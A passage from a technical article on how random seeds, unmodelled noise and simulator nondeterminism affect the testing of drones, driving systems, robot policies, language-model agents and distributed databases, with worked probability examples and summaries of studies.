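*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) recommended sticky actions instead. In each frame, the game ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. A change of button therefore takes effect on time with probability 0.75. If a memorised plan needs ten such changes to take effect in exactly the right frame, all ten will do so only 5.6% of the time. With 20 changes, this falls to 0.3%. The Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions because it could not notice a late press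 and correct for it.

The Brute is fairly easy to expose by changing the starting state, which usually makes a memorised plan go wrong. Dependence on the noise can be much harder to detect in a system that reacts to its surroundings. In the drone example, suppose a second controller corrects the height error like the first, but has also learned the gusts of seed 7 and steers against each one in advance.

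| Controller | Average height error, seed 7 | Crash within ten steps, seed 7 | Crash within ten steps, new noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the height error | 0.22 m | 0% | 48% |
| Also steers against the remembered gusts | 0 m | 0% | 90% |

With new noise, the second controller often steers against a gust that never comes and crashes nearly twice as often as the first. With seed 7 it looks perfect from every starting height, because it cancels the initial error too. A tester could try a thousand starting heights with seed 7 and still choose the more dangerous controller.

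A learned policy could only do this if it observed the time or recognised the sequence from the first few gusts, and most policies would probably learn the noise less completely. But a reproducible score doesn't rule it out. Haridevan and colleagues got identical drone scores with one environment seed, which shows that the training was repeatable but not how the policies would cope with a different environment seed.

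## Which failures are missed when noise lies outside the transition model?

A tester who knows that a campaign repeats its noise can change the seed. Unmodelled noise is harder to deal with, because the tester neither sets it nor knows its probability, and may not know it exists. Which failures it hides depends on whether it changes between runs. If it stays the same, the tester can find only the failures that are possible with that one noise sequence. If it changes, every failure remains possible, but an input that can cause a crash will often pass. The tester's calculated probability for the crash may then leave out the noise that helped cause it.

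### A crash that needs a gust and a sensor dropout

Suppose a drone crashes only if a gust exceeds two standard deviations (probability 0.023) and its height sensor drops out in a particular pattern (probability 0.01). If the two are independent, the probability that both occur in a run is about 0.00023. The tester can set the gust but cannot access the module that produces the dropouts. In the notation of the first section, the gust is x and the dropout pattern is u.

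The sensor module may start from the same built-in seed in every run, so its noise pattern never changes. That pattern has a 99% chance of being harmless, in which case no gust can cause the crash, however long the tester searches. In the remaining 1% of cases, the pattern is the dangerous one and every strong gust causes a crash.

| Dropout pattern | Crash rate with random gusts | Crash rate if every gust is strong |
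|---|---|---|
| Frozen and harmless (99% chance) | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen and dangerous (1% chance) | 2.3% | 100% |
| New in every run | 0.023% | 1% |

If the simulator repeats the same noise pattern in every run, the tester measures a crash rate that is either zero or 100 times too high. More runs make this estimate look more precise but don't correct it.

If the pattern changes in every run, a strong gust causes a crash once in 100 runs. The tester then needs 299 runs with a strong gust for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. A tester who also drew the gusts at random would need about 13,200 runs, so choosing the gust still saves many runs. But a search that stops testing strong gusts after ten passes misses the crash 90% of the time. Even if the search finds the crash, an engineer who reruns the same gust ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and may dismiss the first one as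 a glitch.

The recorded probability is also wrong. Adaptive stress testing counts only the disturbances it chose, so the probability would include the strong gust but not the dropout. Suppose the drone also crashes whenever a gust exceeds three standard deviations, whether or not the sensor drops out. That happens in 0.135% of runs, about six times as often as the crash that needs a dropout. The search would still rank the dropout crash as more likely because it needs a weaker gust.

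Importance sampling works better if the dropout pattern changes between runs. Let P(u) be the probability of a crash over all gusts when the dropout pattern is u. The true crash probability is the average of P(u) over all patterns. If each run draws a new pattern with its real-world probability, the estimate converges to this average, and the usual weights p(x)/q(x) remain correct. If the pattern is frozen, the estimate converges to P(u) for that pattern alone.

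Averaging over unmodelled noise tells us about the drone only if the noise occurs with realistic probabilities. Sensor dropouts have some real-world frequency that a simulator module might reproduce. But the order in which a busy test computer finishes its calculations has no equivalent in a real flight, so averaging over it describes the simulator on that computer rather than the drone.

### Driving simulators that vary between identical runs

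Chance and colleagues measured how much repeated runs varied in an early version of CARLA (0.9.6). They staged six encounters at a T-junction and ran each one 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, so no driving software was making decisions, and the simulator advanced in fixed steps of 0.05 seconds. The researchers also ran other programs on the same machine to load its processors by up to 95%. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at each moment across the repeated runs, and set 1 cm as the limit for a usable test.

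| Encounter | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | Under 0.001 cm |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Under 0.001 cm | Under 0.001 cm |
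| Two pedestrians collide | Under 0.001 cm | Under 0.001 cm |

Collisions and heavy loads caused almost all of the variation above the limit. Chance and colleagues also tried the game engine's settings for more deterministic behaviour, but these didn't reduce the variation significantly.

Large deviations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by roughly 10 cm or more. At that rate, a tester who ran the simulator 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation and might conclude that the simulator is deterministic.

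Variation in position does not necessarily change a test result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) examined test results in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*. They cut long driving scenarios from CARLA's public benchmark into 128 shorter scenarios of about five minutes each. They ran each one ten times with TransFuser++, a driving system that they had concluded did not contribute to the variation. In each run they counted violations of eight safety rules, such as collisions and running a red light. The counts differed between runs in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%).

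They are right to call these scenarios only "potentially flaky", because a scenario counts as flaky if the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others, even though it fails the test every time. The share of scenarios that switch between pass and fail could therefore be below 31%. On the other hand, ten runs will miss many scenarios that rarely fail.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated their earlier work with a newer version of CARLA and different scenarios. They used 220 short routes, each with a single dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Both studies also tested MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, with a different driving system.

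| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA version | 0.9.10.1 | 0.9.15 |
| CARLA scenarios with differing results | 40 of 128 (31.3%) | 96 of 220 (43.6%) |
| CARLA scenarios with three or more different results | 12 | 46 |
| MetaDrive scenarios with differing results | 0 of 200 | 3 of 1,000 |

The newer CARLA release clearly had not solved the problem, but the higher share in the follow-up doesn't mean that CARLA got worse, since the scenarios and the version of the driving system also changed. The MetaDrive results show again how easily testers can miss rare flakiness. If 3 in 1,000 scenarios are flaky, a sample of 200 contains no flaky scenarios 55% of the time.

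In the follow-up, the researchers also compared the recorded sensor readings and driving commands from two runs of each scenario to find when they first differed. All 220 pairs of CARLA runs diverged, and in 217 of them the first difference appeared within the first three sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that most of the variation enters while CARLA sets up the scenario. They suggest that the simulator might become much more repeatable if its developers could fix the set-up.

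They also report that the average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. This is a smaller difference than it sounds, because they multiply together the similarities of every reading and command up to that point. At 20 steps per second, there are 480 readings and commands in 12 seconds, so an average similarity of 99.5% for each is enough to bring the product down to about 10%.

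A tester may not be able to recover the missing information afterwards. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it managed to place in the scene. If a tester asks for 50 cars and the simulator places 50 in one run and 48 in the next, the number of cars becomes unmodelled noise. The tester couldn't tell from the simulator's records whether a crash depended on the two extra cars.

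### When a search relies on one run

Flakiness does more harm when an algorithm uses the result of one run to choose the next. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied its effect on automated testing with randomised algorithms in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) summarise the results in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. Soft flakiness, the milder form, affected between 4% and 68% of the generated tests, depending on the test configuration. Hard flakiness, the more severe form, reached 74% in some configurations. Rerunning the tests could substantially change both the scores that guided the algorithms and the number of failures they found.

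For example, suppose a search looks for scenarios in which a car comes close to a cyclist. In one scenario the average gap is 2 metres, and in another it is 2.3 metres. If unmodelled noise gives each measured gap a standard deviation of 30 cm, a single run of each makes the safer scenario look more dangerous 24% of the time. The search then explores variations of the safer scenario. Averaging ten runs of each cuts the error rate to 1.3%, but takes ten times as long.

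Valle and colleagues examined what happens after a search has found a failure. Engineers often use delta debugging to reduce a long failing test to the part that matters. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the test into parts, such as groups of passenger calls in a test of a lift system.
2. It runs each part alone, and then runs the test with each part left out.
3. If a shorter version still fails, that version becomes the new test.
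4. If none fails, the algorithm divides the test into smaller parts and tries again.
5. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

Each decision in step 3 assumes that one run is enough to tell whether a shorter version fails. But if the shorter version fails in only 30% of runs, the algorithm will reject it 70% of the time after a single run, leaving the engineer with a test full of irrelevant events. Ten runs reduce that chance to 2.8%. Valle and colleagues therefore run each candidate repeatedly, group similar failures, and check statistically whether the shorter test still produces the original kind of failure. Because this is slow, they developed two faster versions. One tries reductions speculatively and does the repeated checks only when necessary. The other also looks for stable moments in the simulated environment from which a shorter test could start.

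These methods were tested on two systems whose randomness comes from different sources. One is an industrial program from the lift manufacturer Orona that assigns lifts to passengers using a randomised algorithm, tested in a deterministic simulator. The other is a wheeled robot simulated in Gazebo, where the physics engine, delayed messages and the varying speed of the robot's neural network change the outcome. The new methods shortened the tests considerably and made debugging faster. Surprisingly, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals.

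A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a robot's route has 20 sections, and in each one noise has a 5% chance of pushing the robot away from the position where it would fail. The full test then reproduces the failure 36% of the time. If 15 of those sections are unnecessary, a test with only the other five reproduces it 77% of the time. Shortening the test wouldn't help with the drone, because its crash requires a dropout as well as a gust, and the tester can't set the dropout. A strong gust would still cause a crash only once in 100 runs, however short the test.

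### Discarding flaky tests

Many testers remove tests that give different results when repeated. The dataset in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, excludes flaky driving tests, which made up between 1% and 5% of the total, depending on the definition of a failure. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), researchers have proposed very few other remedies for flaky simulation-based tests.

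Removing these flaky tests may also remove the scenarios in which the system is closest to failing. This is an inference from how flakiness arises; these studies did not measure it. Suppose unmodelled noise makes the smallest gap between a car and an obstacle vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30 cm, and a gap of zero or less counts as a collision. The tester runs each scenario ten times and drops it if some runs end in a collision and others don't.

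| Average gap | Collision in a single run | Chance that the tester drops the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.00003% | 0.0003% |
| 0.9 m | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 m | 2.3% | 21% |
| 0.3 m | 16% | 82% |
| 0 m | 50% | 99.8% |

The tester keeps the scenarios with wide gaps and drops most of those with narrow gaps, so a measurable failure rate can be reported as zero. For example, if 950 of 1,000 scenarios never lead to a crash and the other 50 lead to one in 20% of runs, the overall failure rate is 1%. After ten runs of each scenario, the tester drops about 45 of the 50 dangerous ones, and the other five have passed every time. The campaign then reports about 955 scenarios and no crashes.

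A developer can reply that some flaky results come from defects in the simulator. In the most variable scenario of the first CARLA study, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but the number of collisions CARLA reported ranged from zero to five. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect a known fault in the collision sensor, which could report several collisions for one video frame. The changing count is not evidence of how well the car drives. *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of simulated driving tests, adds that faulty test code can also make results vary, and that flaky tests delay releases by causing automated builds to fail.

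Another scenario from the same study is harder to dismiss. The car arrived at a four-way stop at the same time as a red car. In one run it crossed safely, in another it hit the red car, and in a third neither car could move. In a fourth it got stuck, then tried to push through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in position led to these outcomes.

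The two scenarios need different treatment, even if a simulator defect contributed to both. At the barrier, the defect changed the reported number of collisions while the car behaved the same way each time. At the junction, the simulator probably added only a small disturbance, and the driving system reacted to it very differently from run to run. Real cars never arrive at a junction in exactly the same position twice, so a driving system this sensitive could cause a crash on a real road. A tester can often tell these cases apart by looking at the recordings before dropping a test.

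*Simulator Ensembles* discusses combining the results of two simulators, assuming that tests on which they agree are less likely to be flaky. This helps expose a defect that only one simulator has. But two good simulators may also disagree because a scenario is on the border between passing and failing, and a tester who trusts only the results they agree on would miss such scenarios.

Keeping flaky tests and running them many times takes a lot of time. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours. At 13 minutes per run, repeating one scenario 299 times would take almost 65 hours on a single machine.

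### Random choices by the system under test

Unmodelled noise can also come from the system under test. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, on four simulated tasks. The model draws its movements at random. Each test seed determined the scene but not these draws, and the researchers ran the model three times on every seed.

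| Task | Success rate | Seeds on which the three runs disagreed | Expected if the seed made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 60% | 75% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 51% | 72% |
| Place an object to the left | 38.3% | 39% | 71% |
| Place an object to the right | 34.0% | 43% | 67% |

The last column, 3b(1 − b), where b is the success rate, gives the chance that three independent attempts do not all have the same result. If the seed fully determined the result, runs with the same seed would never disagree. In the hammer task, the observed disagreement rate of 60% is much closer to the 75% expected from independent attempts than to zero, so most of the uncertainty about the result remained after the tester fixed the seed.

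Sheng and colleagues then seeded the model's sampling as well. On 100 hammer scenes, all three runs of each scene now agreed, so the simulator was deterministic and all of the earlier disagreement had come from the model's sampling.

An engineer who makes a useless change and retries a failed seed once may still see a success. The study tested a small program that briefly takes over when the robot seems stuck. In the hammer task, 63.5% of the failed runs succeeded with this program, but 43.2% also succeeded when the researchers reran the model on the same seed without it.

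The researchers ran the same code eleven times on the same hammer scenes, and the highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points. Sampling alone should have produced a difference of about 9 points, or somewhat more because each scene appeared three times. They did not identify the cause of the extra variation.

Fixing the model's sampling seed makes a failure repeatable, but Sheng and colleagues did not fix it in their main experiments because a deployed robot would also draw its movements at random. Testing with a fixed seed can miss a rare dangerous movement, just as testing with a frozen dropout pattern can miss the drone's crash.

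### Hosted language models

The same problem arises when a language model controls an agent. A setting called temperature determines how randomly the model chooses each word or word fragment. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the one with the highest score, so it makes no random draw and the seed should make no difference.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites two studies showing that the output can still vary. Atil and colleagues (2024) found that repeated runs at temperature zero do not generally give identical output. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that when the calculations use 16-bit numbers, the output can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the computer handles together.

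Rounding can have this effect because 16-bit numbers are coarse. In one common format, bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart. Scores of 10.01 and 10.02 would both become 10, and adding in a slightly different order could push either of them up to the next number. The model then picks a different word, and everything it writes afterwards may change. If a company hosts the model, the tester usually cannot control which other requests the company's computers are handling at the same time.

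Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran their own small test at temperature 1.0, where the model does draw at random. They sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four repeated calls reproduced the earlier answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. Four calls is a very small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that the hosting service had silently ignored the seed. The comparison also doesn't show how often such variation changes an agent's actions or whether it makes them more dangerous.

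### Identical snapshots with different noise

Testers sometimes save a snapshot of a simulation partway through and resume from it several times, for instance to find which change would have prevented a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined whether a run resumed from a snapshot matches the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls software tools to fill hidden slots in a grid. A tool call can fail at random, with a probability the tester sets.

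A fixed program that knew the right answers made the calls, without a language model, and retried those that failed up to ten times per slot. The researchers took snapshots of 24 different states and computed a digital fingerprint of each, which changes if the stored data change. They then restored copies of each snapshot and checked that the fingerprints matched.

With random tool failures switched off, the copies passed this check in every state the researchers tried. To test the check, they made 45 small changes to the stored data, and the fingerprint detected all of them. However, a fingerprint can't detect differences in something the snapshot never stored. The benchmark drew its tool failures from a random stream that belonged to the whole running program, and the snapshot did not record the generator state, which determines the position in that stream.

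The researchers first restored the snapshots without setting any seed. The five copies of each snapshot had identical fingerprints, but their tool failures differed in 17 of the 24 states at a failure probability of 5%, and in 22 at 20%. A tester who compared the copies would at least have noticed a problem.

They then gave the original run and the restored copies the same seed. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the two runs or sets of runs differed.

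| Comparison | Tool failure 5% | Tool failure 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and a state rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and restored snapshot, different seed for each state | 9 | 20 |
| Original run and restored snapshot, one seed for all states | 18 | 24 |
| Five restored copies, compared with each other | 0 | 0 |
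| Original run and snapshot restored with its generator state | 0 | 0 |

All five copies agreed with each other in every state, even where they all differed from the original run. The toy generator from the first section, which draws 6, 1, 8 and 11 with seed 7, shows how this happens. Suppose a tool call fails if the draw is below 4, and the original run has used two draws when the tester takes the snapshot. Its next two draws are 8 and 11, so both calls succeed. Each restored copy restarts the sequence and draws 6 and 1, so its second call fails, no matter how many copies the tester restores.

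Setting the right seed hardly helped. With a different seed for each state, the restored runs differed from the originals in 38% of states at the lower failure probability and 83% at the higher one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that two unrelated noise sequences would have differed in about 45% and 84% of states, respectively.

The row with one seed for all states follows the benchmark's own practice. Each state belonged to one of six task domains, and the matching states in all six domains received the same noise. The 24 states therefore had only four different original noise sequences, so the figures 18 and 24 are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers added the version with a separate seed for each state after seeing this result, and they disclose that they chose it as their main result only afterwards.

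Saving the generator state with the snapshot and restoring it before continuing removed every difference from the original run at both failure probabilities. Replaying all the earlier steps from the start worked equally well, which supports the use of replay in adaptive stress testing to return to an earlier state. Both methods might still be insufficient for the benchmark's own program, which runs several tasks at once on a shared random stream, because the order in which the tasks draw numbers could still vary.

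A restored state can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to random numbers. In a second environment, AppWorld, the researchers copied the saved database files back into place, but the program ignored them without any error message and kept using a version in memory. The researchers found the problem by comparing fingerprints, and after they cleared the memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

Despite these differences, the final grade was the same in every comparison, because the fixed program kept retrying until its calls succeeded and tool failures only delayed it. A tester who looked only at the grades would have concluded that the snapshots worked perfectly. The experiment shows that a snapshot can reproduce the wrong noise, but not that this caused any safety failure to go unnoticed. An agent that gives up after a failed call, or tries a riskier tool instead, might well get a different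 grade, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how a language model would react.

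## Can a test campaign be both repeatable and varied?

Defenders of fixed seeds want to be able to replay any run, while their critics want a campaign to include many noise sequences. These goals conflict only if the tester resets the random number generator to the same state before every run. A tester can instead give each run its own noise and record what is needed to recreate it, as database developers have done for years. Every run is then repeatable, and the next campaign can use noise that no earlier one contained.

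### Thousands of seeds in database testing

A distributed database keeps copies of its data, called replicas, on several computers, and the replicas must agree even if a disk fails or messages arrive late. Many bugs appear only when several such events happen in a particular order, which developers could hardly recreate on real machines. Deterministic simulation testing makes that order depend on a seed:

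1. The developers run the database's real code in a simulator that replaces the clock, the network and the disks.
2. The seed determines which faults occur and when, such as lost messages, corrupted data and crashed replicas.
3. The program checks the safety rules throughout the run.
4. If a check fails, the developers save the seed and the version of the code.
5. The next run starts from a new seed.

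TigerBeetle is a database for financial transactions. According to its *Deterministic Simulation Testing* documentation, the seed and the Git commit hash, which identifies one version of the code, are enough to replay a failure exactly. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes how the simulator also compares checksums, short numbers computed from the data, whenever two replicas have processed the same request. A mismatch stops the run before any user receives a wrong answer, so each seed has more chances to reveal a bug.

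FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations every night. Moonpool's *Seed-Driven Reproducibility*, part of the manual for a simulation framework, recommends running 1,000 seeds for every code change and 100,000 overnight. If a bug appears with one seed in 10,000, running 1,000 seeds has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and running 100,000 is almost certain to.

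The share of seeds that fail doesn't show how often FoundationDB will fail in use. Its developers make simulated machines fail at very short intervals, so faults are much more common than in a real data centre. To estimate the failure rate in use, they would have to correct for this, as importance sampling does.

Making a simulator fully deterministic can be hard. S2's *Deterministic simulation testing for async Rust* describes tests of a distributed data system that already ran on one thread with a simulated network. Some failures from the engineers' automated builds still did not recur on their own computers, and some runs differed even on the same type of machine. The engineers found that network messages contained real timestamps and that a common data structure in the Rust programming language used its own random values. They fixed this by intercepting all requests for the time or for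 random numbers, including those from other people's code. They credit the tests with finding 17 notable problems, but don't compare this with what other methods would have found.

Driving simulators are harder to control. Osikowicz and colleagues found that even identical CARLA runs diverge, so saving a seed and a code version would not guarantee an exact replay of a crash. The tester would have to remove the remaining variation or record it.

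### Giving every noise source its own seed

A campaign with many scenarios, runs and noise sources needs many seeds, and producing them by simple arithmetic can give different runs the same seed. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and adds the scenario number to the run number to get the seed. Run 5 of scenario 3 then has the same seed as run 3 of scenario 5. The sums range only from 2 to 110, so the 1,000 runs share 109 seeds.

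A hash function avoids this. It turns any text into a number that looks random, always gives the same number for the same text, and gives a completely different one after even a small change. The tester can compute

seed = hash(campaign seed, scenario, run, component)

where the component is a noise source such as the wind or the camera. The tester only has to save the campaign seed, because the program can recompute all the others. Adding a second camera doesn't change the seed for the wind. To compare two controllers with common random numbers, the tester leaves the controller's name out of the hash, so both get the same seeds.

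*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether language-model agents can plan trips at the lowest cost. The agents choose between software tools with different prices. The program seeds each tool's price with a hash of the campaign seed, the user's request and the tool's name, so prices differ from one request to the next, but every model gets the same prices for the same request. Qian and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other campaign seeds and report consistent results.

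They use simpler arithmetic to seed disruptions during a task, such as a price change or a tool failure. The seed for the i-th disruption is the request's seed plus 100i. Two requests whose seeds are exactly 100 apart would share some disruption seeds, though this is unlikely if the seeds are spread over a wide range. Only the content of each disruption is fixed in advance. After the first disruption, the timing depends on what the agent has done, so two agents that behave differently may face the next one at different points.

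Chip designers have long used separate random streams because they test new designs with random inputs. Smith (2013), in *Random Stability in SystemVerilog*, explains that SystemVerilog, a language for describing and testing chips, gives each process in a test its own stream. But processes get their seeds from a parent in the order they start, so adding one early can change the seeds of all later ones. UVM, a library of standard test components, avoids this by setting each component's seed from a hash of its type and its full name within the test. Engineers can then add components freely, but renaming one changes its seed and the seeds of everything below it, so permanent identifiers would be safer than names.

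A short program for a campaign might look like this:

```
campaign_seed = random 64-bit number
save campaign_seed, code version and all settings

for i = 1 to m:
    scenario = choose_scenario(hash(campaign_seed, "scenario", i))
    for j = 1 to k:
        for each noise source x:
            seed x with hash(campaign_seed, i, j, name of x)
        run the system in the scenario
        save i, j, the result and a hash of each source's noise
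        if the run failed:
            add the scenario and its full noise to the regression set

run every test in the regression set
repeat 1% of the runs and compare the saved hashes
```

The tester may also want to save the simulation partway through a run. The saved data must include the state of every generator, which the agent snapshots in the previous section lacked. Restoring those states continues the run with the same noise, while setting new seeds gives new noise from the same situation. *Issue 32*, a newsletter article on deterministic simulation testing, suggests branching runs this way to examine unusual situations more closely. For example, a tester could save a drone's flight as it reaches a wall, then continue it with 100 different gust sequences. The results would show how often the drone crashes from that position, but not how often it gets there.

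Smith points out that each chip simulator stores the state of its random number generator in its own format, so a state saved in one simulator can't be used in another.

### Old failures, fresh seeds and held-out seeds

A team can use a frozen set of tests to decide whether to accept a code change, and fresh seeds to look for unknown failures. The frozen set contains noise that caused past failures. If a fresh seed causes a failure, the team can run the previous version with the same noise to check whether the bug was there before the change.

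The seed can also come from the code version. Marionette's *tigerbeetle lessons*, development notes for another simulation-testing tool, describe a TigerBeetle program that converts a commit hash into a seed. Each version gets different noise, and anyone who knows the version can repeat the test. This also makes it harder to choose a lucky seed, although a developer could still make trivial changes until one version passed.

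Once developers have used a set of seeds to improve a system, they need different seeds to measure how safe it is. Suppose a team has 50 controllers, each of which fails with 5% of noise sequences, but not the same 5%. The team tests them all on the same 100 seeds and keeps the one with the fewest failures. On average, the chosen controller fails on only 0.9% of those seeds, but it would still fail on 5% of new ones.

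Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025), in *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, use separate evaluation seeds in part of their study. They compare algorithms that search for good settings for simulated robots and other systems, and treat the noise in two ways:

- With "natural" noise, every simulated episode gets a new seed. The researchers evaluate the chosen settings on 10 or 30 other seeds, which the search algorithm never sees.
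- With "frozen" noise, the algorithm scores every setting on the same 10 or 50 seeds. The researchers report the best score on those seeds.

All the algorithms generally did better with frozen noise. But those scores come from the same seeds that guided the search, so they don't show how well the chosen settings would perform under new noise. A tester could search with frozen noise, which is easier, and use new seeds for the final evaluation.

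*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) uses separate seeds for training and evaluation in a simulator where agents learn to defend computer networks. Reported results use a fixed set of 20 evaluation seeds, which makes results from different research groups comparable. But a set of 20 random seeds has a 36% chance of missing a failure that affects 5% of noise sequences. Developers who see their results on these seeds may also start adjusting their agents to them, which would defeat the purpose of holding the seeds out of training.

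### How parallel jobs end up with the same noise

Large campaigns often run on many computers at once, which may all start from the same default seed. This happened in CbmRoot, the simulation software for a particle physics experiment in Germany. The developers' note *Set random seed when running a simulation* explains that the generator always started from the same value, which sometimes gave strange results in large simulations with several jobs.

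The note doesn't describe those results, but if 1,000 jobs each simulate 1,000 events with the same settings and seed, the team gets 1,000 copies of the same 1,000 events. Someone who treats them as a million independent events will calculate a standard error about 32 times too small.

CbmRoot's developers switched to seeds based on the system time in steps of 100 nanoseconds, and let users set a seed themselves. If 1,000 jobs start at random moments within one second, there is about a 5% chance that at least two share a seed. A run with a time-based seed is repeatable only if the program records the seed.

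Seeding from a coarser clock makes repeated seeds more likely. The developers of WiredTiger, MongoDB's storage engine, had a test program that took its first seed from the time in seconds and added 1 for each further run. Macko, in *Fix random seed initialization in the model*, points out that two tests started at about the same time would try mostly the same seeds. If they started five seconds apart and each did 1,000 runs, they would share 995 seeds.

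Smith describes a chip-testing team whose regression tests were finding few bugs. The team seeded the tests with the date and time but ran them at the same time every day, so only the date changed. After the team switched to properly random seeds, the tests found "all sorts of bugs". Smith gives no numbers, and similar seeds do little harm if the generator mixes them well. But the anecdote shows that seeds can change every day and still produce less varied tests than a team expects.

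Random seeds can also coincide by chance. If a tester draws n seeds from N possible values, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The table shows what to expect from 100,000 seeds.

| Possible seeds | Expected matching pairs | Expected number of different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 32,767 (the random numbers of the bash command line) | 153,000 | 31,200 |
| 2³² (32-bit seeds) | 1.2 | 99,999 |
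| 2⁶⁴ (64-bit seeds) | 0.0000000003 | 100,000 |

With 32-bit seeds, there is a 69% chance that at least two runs share a seed, but this wastes only a run or two. If every run uses the same scenario, drawing seeds from the bash command line, which Smith describes as a favourite but limited method, wastes more than two thirds of the runs.

### When a saved seed no longer reproduces its failure

With the seed and the code version, engineers can replay a failure in the old code. To check a repair, they have to run the new code, where the same seed may produce different noise.

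In the drone example, with seed 9, the first random number is 0, which produces a gust that crashes the drone immediately. Suppose an engineer adds a line that draws one random number at the start, to give the log file a unique name. That line uses up the 0. With the same controller, the drone then gets the next ten draws, none of which is 0, and passes the ten-step test.

Chip engineers know this problem well. In the forum discussion *Random Stability Change Detection*, an engineer posting as jeremy.ralph describes fixing a bug and rerunning the failing seed. The condition that caused the failure no longer occurs, so the test passes whether or not the fix works. In another example, one of 1,000 seeds fails in a fast mode, but the failure disappears when an engineer reruns that seed in debug mode. He has even seen the noise shift after a change to how much detail the test logs.

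Smith lists four causes in SystemVerilog:

- A process makes its random draws in a different order.
- Someone inserts a new process before existing ones.
- Processes that start during the test do so in a different order.
- The program creates its objects in a different order.

All parts of Moonpool's simulator share one generator, and its developers welcome such shifts because small code changes then lead the simulator into new situations. That is reasonable for fresh seeds, which are meant to add variety. In a regression set, the same shift can silently replace a test for a known bug with an unrelated test.

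The safest way to preserve a failure is to save the noise values themselves. A file of the drone's gusts will reproduce the first gust even if the new code draws extra random numbers or uses another generator. The engineer can then run both versions of the code on the same gusts. The drone should still crash with the old code, which confirms that the test contains the dangerous noise, and the repaired code should pass. But the saved values may not fit if the repair changes how many random numbers the simulator needs, for instance because the drone now takes a longer route.

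Engineers can also write a test that creates the dangerous condition directly. TigerBeetle's developers do this for specific situations, typically in 30 to 40 lines of code. Engineers can then run new seeds as a further check on the repair. If 2% of seeds caused the failure before the repair and the repair did nothing, 149 new seeds have a 95% chance of triggering the failure at least once.

### How many scenarios, and how many seeds for each?

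With a limited budget, the tester has to choose between running more scenarios and running each scenario with more seeds. Suppose the tester draws m scenarios at random and runs each with k fresh seeds. Let pᵢ be the probability that scenario i fails, B the variance of pᵢ between scenarios, and W the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance caused by noise within a scenario. The variance of the measured failure rate follows in three steps:

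1. In scenario i, the share of failures over k runs varies around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k. The average over all scenarios is W/k.
2. The probabilities pᵢ themselves vary with variance B, so the result for a randomly chosen scenario has a total variance of B + W/k.
3. Averaging over m independent scenarios divides this by m.

The result is

Variance = B/m + W/(mk)

More seeds per scenario reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. For a fixed total of n = mk runs, the variance is (kB + W)/n, which is smallest when k = 1. If every run uses the same resources, the best way to estimate an average failure rate is therefore to use a new scenario and a new seed for each run.

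Suppose 10% of scenarios fail under half of all noise sequences and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is then 5%, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. The tester can do at most 1,000 runs.

| Scenarios | Seeds per scenario | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 |

Running new scenarios is also better than repeating old ones for finding a first failure. In the same example, 100 scenarios run once each miss the problem 0.6% of the time. Ten scenarios run ten times each miss it 35% of the time, usually because none of the ten is dangerous.

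The answer changes if scenarios are expensive to prepare. If preparing one costs as much as r runs, the best number of seeds per scenario is about

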